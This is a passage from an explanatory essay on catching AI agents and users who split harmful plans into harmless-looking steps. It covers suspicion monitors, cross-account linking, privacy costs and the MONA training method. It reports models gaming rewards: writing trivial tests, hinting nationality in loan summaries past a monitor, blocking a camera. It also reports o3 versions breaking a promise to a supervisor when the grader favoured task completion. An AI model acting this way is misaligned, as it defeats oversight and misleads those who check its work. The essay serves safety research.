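Another approach is to keep the original text of only the most suspicious requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) first tried a monitor that reads a user's most recent requests, up to about 100. It worked when half the requests were harmful, but failed when long stretches of ordinary use pushed the harmful ones outside that window. Lookback windows for cash deposits have the same weakness. The researchers then stored the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores from the user's whole history and had a model judge them together.

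This raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. A smaller model with special training improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the record is much more useful to a model that can reason about how the requests fit together. The users were simulated and made between 10 and 400 requests each. False alarms still rose considerably when only a small share of requests were harmful, as would be the case for most real users.

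### Linking strangers' accounts

A record for each user doesn't help if one person has several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for related requests across all accounts, in four stages:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. A program turns the text into a list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
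3. The system compares the list with the averages of existing groups, and adds the request to the closest group or starts a new one.
4. If a request is suspicious enough by itself, or a group has collected enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse.

Comparing a new request with group averages takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic because the language model at the last stage rarely had to run.

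The researchers hid 50 divided hacking exercises among ordinary agent conversations, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The new monitor caught 65.8% of the exercises while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. At an 85% catch rate, the new monitor refused something in 4.3% of harmless conversations, and the ordinary one in 9%. The new monitor also caught the exercises about 30% earlier.

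The improvement is real, but it shrank as the researchers added harmless traffic. A public service would presumably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At a false refusal rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 of them.

The method also links steps because they resemble each other, which suits a hacking task split into many fragments. But some dangerous combinations consist of steps that look nothing alike. For example, one step might move an archive to storage that only the supplier can restore, and another might cancel the supplier's support contract. The method would probably put these in different groups. Within a company, it would be better to link steps by what they affect. A monitor that listed every recent step affecting the archive or its supplier would show these two together, even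 if different agents took them.

### Who can link the steps, and the cost to privacy

A company can link its own agents' steps fairly easily, because it owns the logs and can give every task an identifier that sub-agents inherit. The provider of a public AI service can link sessions under one account, but it has to guess which accounts belong to the same person. If someone splits a plan between two providers, neither sees the whole plan.

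Providers could rely less on guessing by checking users' identities. Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that opening many accounts already takes effort and may look unusual, and that stronger identity or payment checks would make it harder. Banks have to identify their customers for similar reasons. But such checks would also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an illness or an abusive partner.

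Linking also means storing, comparing and sometimes reading more people's conversations, and nearly all of those people have done nothing wrong. Sumers and colleagues report that under Anthropic's system, summaries have the same access restrictions as the original conversations, and only the team responsible for preventing misuse works with them. These restrictions are sensible because a summary of a person's requests over a month can reveal more than any single conversation. Linking across accounts can also be unfair, since a monitor may refuse someone's request partly because strangers have asked for similar things.

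Monitoring a company's own agents intrudes less because the logs are mostly work records, though they still contain employees' messages and customers' data. The company can reduce the intrusion by keeping full logs only briefly and keeping for longer a much shorter record of each step's date, agent, type, amount and affected system. If an agent deletes backup A in March, a one-line record of that deletion is enough for the company to refuse the deletion of backup B in May, without keeping the conversation in which the first deletion happened.

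## Training agents so that splitting brings no reward

Plan reviews and monitors are meant to catch a split plan that an agent is already proposing or carrying out. Developers could also train agents so that splitting a plan earns no reward. Ordinary training can unintentionally teach an agent to split plans.

### How training can teach splitting

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat what it did in its high-scoring attempts. Suppose a developer gives an agent 10 points for getting a new version of a program to customers and subtracts 2 points for each step that a reviewer refuses, and that 30% of versions fail their review. The agent may select an unreviewed version in one step and direct customers to it in another, as in Zhu and Wang's example.

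| What the agent does | Points for the outcome | Penalty for refused steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to release the unreviewed version | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Gets the version reviewed, then releases it if it passes | 7 on average | 0 | 7 |
| Selects the unreviewed version, then directs customers to it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The split plan earns the most, so training reinforces both of its steps. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the split plan contains no refused step. Only the agent that asked openly loses points, so this reward also discourages asking.

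Training can reinforce splitting even if the agent understands none of this, as long as it occasionally produces a split sequence by chance. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one round of training reinforces a behavior in proportion to π × A, where π is the share of attempts that show the behavior and A is how far those attempts score above average. If two habits have the same A, one that appears in 10% of attempts is therefore reinforced ten times as strongly as one that appears in 1%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that a trait can spread merely because it tends to accompany reward, but not if it never appears. Agents already divide large tasks into parts, so split sequences probably appear often enough for training to reinforce them.

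Some developers already combine rewards in roughly this way. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) rewards an agent for the outcome, subtracts points for each action that breaks a rule, and adds some for actions that comply. On a set of command-line tasks, this cut violations from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66, while the success rate stayed low (about 10%, compared with 12% without the penalties). The program that applies the rules checks the current action and the state just before it. It could stop the unreviewed release if the state recorded whether a review had happened and a rule required one. Li and Shi didn't test split plans, and their method doesn't protect against combinations nobody has thought of.

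The developer could instead have a reviewer judge the whole attempt before awarding the 10 points. This is better, but it still rewards any split plan the reviewer fails to recognize. *Steering RL Training* reports that penalties based on a monitor's verdicts reduced reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designer didn't want), but that models sometimes learned to exploit the monitor's flaws.

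### Rewarding each step separately

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind training method that is meant to remove the incentive to split up a bad plan, even when nobody can recognize the plan. In this method, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent learns from one step at a time. An overseer, either a person or a model, provides the foresight by rating how useful each step looks for the rest of the task, and must do so without seeing what the step leads to.

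| Method | What training maximizes when it adjusts step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T), on average |
| MONA | r(i) + A(i) |

Here r(i) is the immediate reward for step i, T is the last step, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A(i) is the overseer's rating. Under ordinary training, the earlier step of selecting the unreviewed version gets credit for the 10 points from the release. With γ = 1, selecting it is worth 10, and asking for a review is worth 7. Under MONA, neither choice gets any credit for the release. If the overseer gives 3 points for asking for a review and 0 for selecting an unreviewed version, the agent learns to ask.

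MONA needs both changes. Many developers already reward individual steps, but if they then add up the rewards in the ordinary way, the agent learns to take steps that look good and also set up a high score later. Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave MONA and ordinary training the same step rewards in their experiments and changed only whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

### Three tests of MONA

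The researchers targeted what they call multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. This is very close to a split plan whose steps interact. They built three environments in which ordinary training would produce this kind of reward hacking.

In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower during training, but its programs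 did better on separate, more thorough tests.

The second environment used invented loan applications. The agent summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, so it could average at most 0.4 without using nationality (0.7 − 0.3). The ordinary agent scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor that looked for nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, and to base its decisions on that tone. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent scored about 0.4,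 and the swap made no difference.

The third was a simple simulated world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Heath (2026) analysed the DeepMind researchers' released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and found that the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games. The MONA agent never blocked it and did the intended task in 99.9% of games. Training with MONA also stopped the blocking in an agent that began by doing it every time, according to *MONA Three Month Later*, an update from the researchers.

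These results are good evidence that the method works as intended, but the researchers designed the environments to produce the problem, and the two environments that used language models had only two steps each. In early versions of the programming test, the model tried to cheat so rarely that ordinary training was safe too. The researchers also tried to test whether two agents would learn to collude in auctions, which would have been relevant to plans spread over several agents. The experiment was inconclusive because the agents never settled into collusion, even with ordinary training.

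### What the agent loses

A MONA agent can't learn even an excellent strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later admired. Training with MONA would probably not have produced that move. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed it for future agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

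How much performance an agent loses depends on the overseer's ratings. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss is zero if the ratings perfectly predict the value of each step under the best strategy. In the box-pushing world, fairly inaccurate ratings still worked if the agent learned from a few steps at a time instead of one, but with too many steps the agent went back to blocking the camera. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows more generally that step rewards preserve the best outcome only if they rank the agent's options correctly, and that a score based on only the latest record can leave out earlier evidence. An overseer should therefore see the agent's earlier steps when rating each new one.

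Rewarding shorter stretches of work can even improve training. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) found that language models learned to write long texts better and more efficiently when training rewarded separate segments. The study didn't test safety, and its result may not carry over to a month-long project, where a bad first step is harder to notice than a weak paragraph.

### Why the overseer must not wait for the result

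Letting the overseer see how things turned out before rating a step can bring back the incentive that MONA removes. In the loan environment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the result to rate the summary. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy responded to the hints even though it had not learned any code.

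The safest overseer judges each step by whether it would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This is restrictive, because people can recognize more good plans than they could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful the step will be when the agent continues. Relying on a prediction market is riskier, since traders may predict a high score without caring how the agent will get it. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and rates every step by it, MONA becomes ordinary training.

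Much current work on training agents instead assigns credit to each step in hindsight. *TRCA* (2026) describes several methods that use finished attempts to estimate how much each step contributed. Hindsight makes credit more accurate, but if a split plan succeeded and nobody noticed the harm, these methods credit every step of the plan.

In the box-pushing world, the DeepMind researchers simulated a less reliable overseer by adding random errors to perfect ratings. Heath instead had simple learned models provide the ratings, which is closer to what a developer would have to do in practice. In the best case, the agent never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also ran most setups only once, with training runs hundreds of times shorter than the original ones. It remains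 unclear whether a realistic overseer can make MONA both safe and useful.

### Split plans that MONA would still reward

MONA works when an early step earns reward only through later ones. But each of the forty $450 purchases can earn its reward immediately, so a short-sighted agent has as much reason as any other to keep buying. The overseer has to rate the twelfth purchase together with the previous eleven, which requires the same running totals that a reviewer needs. The same is true of deleting backups to save money.

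MONA could make commitment worse. Suppose the storage agent's reward is the money it saves each month. If training runs lasted long enough to include the new supplier's $15,000 bill, ordinary training would count it against the decision to switch. A MONA agent learns only from the immediate saving and the overseer's rating, so if the overseer doesn't foresee the bill, the three free months look like pure gain.

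More generally, MONA can't correct an overseer who overvalues a step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that models trained to rate steps tend to score plausible-looking steps above correct ones, unless developers base the ratings on something more reliable. A MONA agent also still benefits from making its current step look better than it is. Developers can limit this by choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but the purpose of a smaller step is harder to see.

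MONA doesn't address plans that the user splits. If someone asks for help with a crime through seven innocent-looking requests, the agent can earn approval for answering each one without planning anything. An agent may also have learned to split plans elsewhere, for example from human writing about how to get around a spending limit, or in another stage of training. It may keep doing so even after MONA stops rewarding it.

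### Models that follow their grader

An agent might also learn a more general lesson from training, which is to do whatever earns reward from its grader (the program or model that scores its work). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training.

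They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that required an editing tool they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
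|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended far more on what it believed about the grader. A similar pattern appeared when a model could finish a task only by falsifying a report. In tests on harmless matters of programming style, models increasingly sided with the grader over users and leadership as training continued, though the trend was clear in some of these tests and weak in others. The versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released, so the percentages don't describe the released model.

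None of these experiments tested splitting, so we can only infer how they apply to it. If an agent cares mainly about its grader's verdict, and the grader judges one step at a time, the agent has a reason to make each step acceptable but no reason to care about the plan as a whole. It might behave well if it believed someone would judge the whole plan, but it could stop once it noticed that nobody was checking.

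### Training agents to disclose the whole plan

An agent usually knows more than its reviewer about what it will do next, so developers could train it to share that information without being asked. They could also train it to treat an approval as covering only what the reviewer understood. If a reviewer approves a free trial without knowing about the $15,000 bill, the agent should not treat that as permission to accept the bill. When it learns something that would probably have changed the reviewer's answer, it should ask again.

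OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, contains related principles. The October 2025 version lists ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, including controlling side effects, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. These principles support disclosure, but they are broader than a rule about what an approval covers. Filling in details can also work against disclosure, because the user may never have considered the parts of the plan that the agent supplies.

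Training for disclosure would have to change the rewards in the first table, where the agent that asks openly gets the lowest score. A developer could stop penalizing refused requests and give some credit for a complete plan, whether or not the reviewer accepts it. The credit should be small, or the agent may learn to propose bad plans to collect it. The developer could then penalize any later step outside the approved plan. There is some reason to expect this to work, because Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific actions that software can check and rewarding the agent for complying. They also found that penalties without any reward for the outcome taught agents to do nothing.

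Stating a plan is a kind of promise, though, and the late version of o3 often broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. An agent might similarly learn to disclose its plans only where it expects somebody to check. A developer could test for this by giving the trained agent tasks with no sign of a grader and comparing what it disclosed with what it did.
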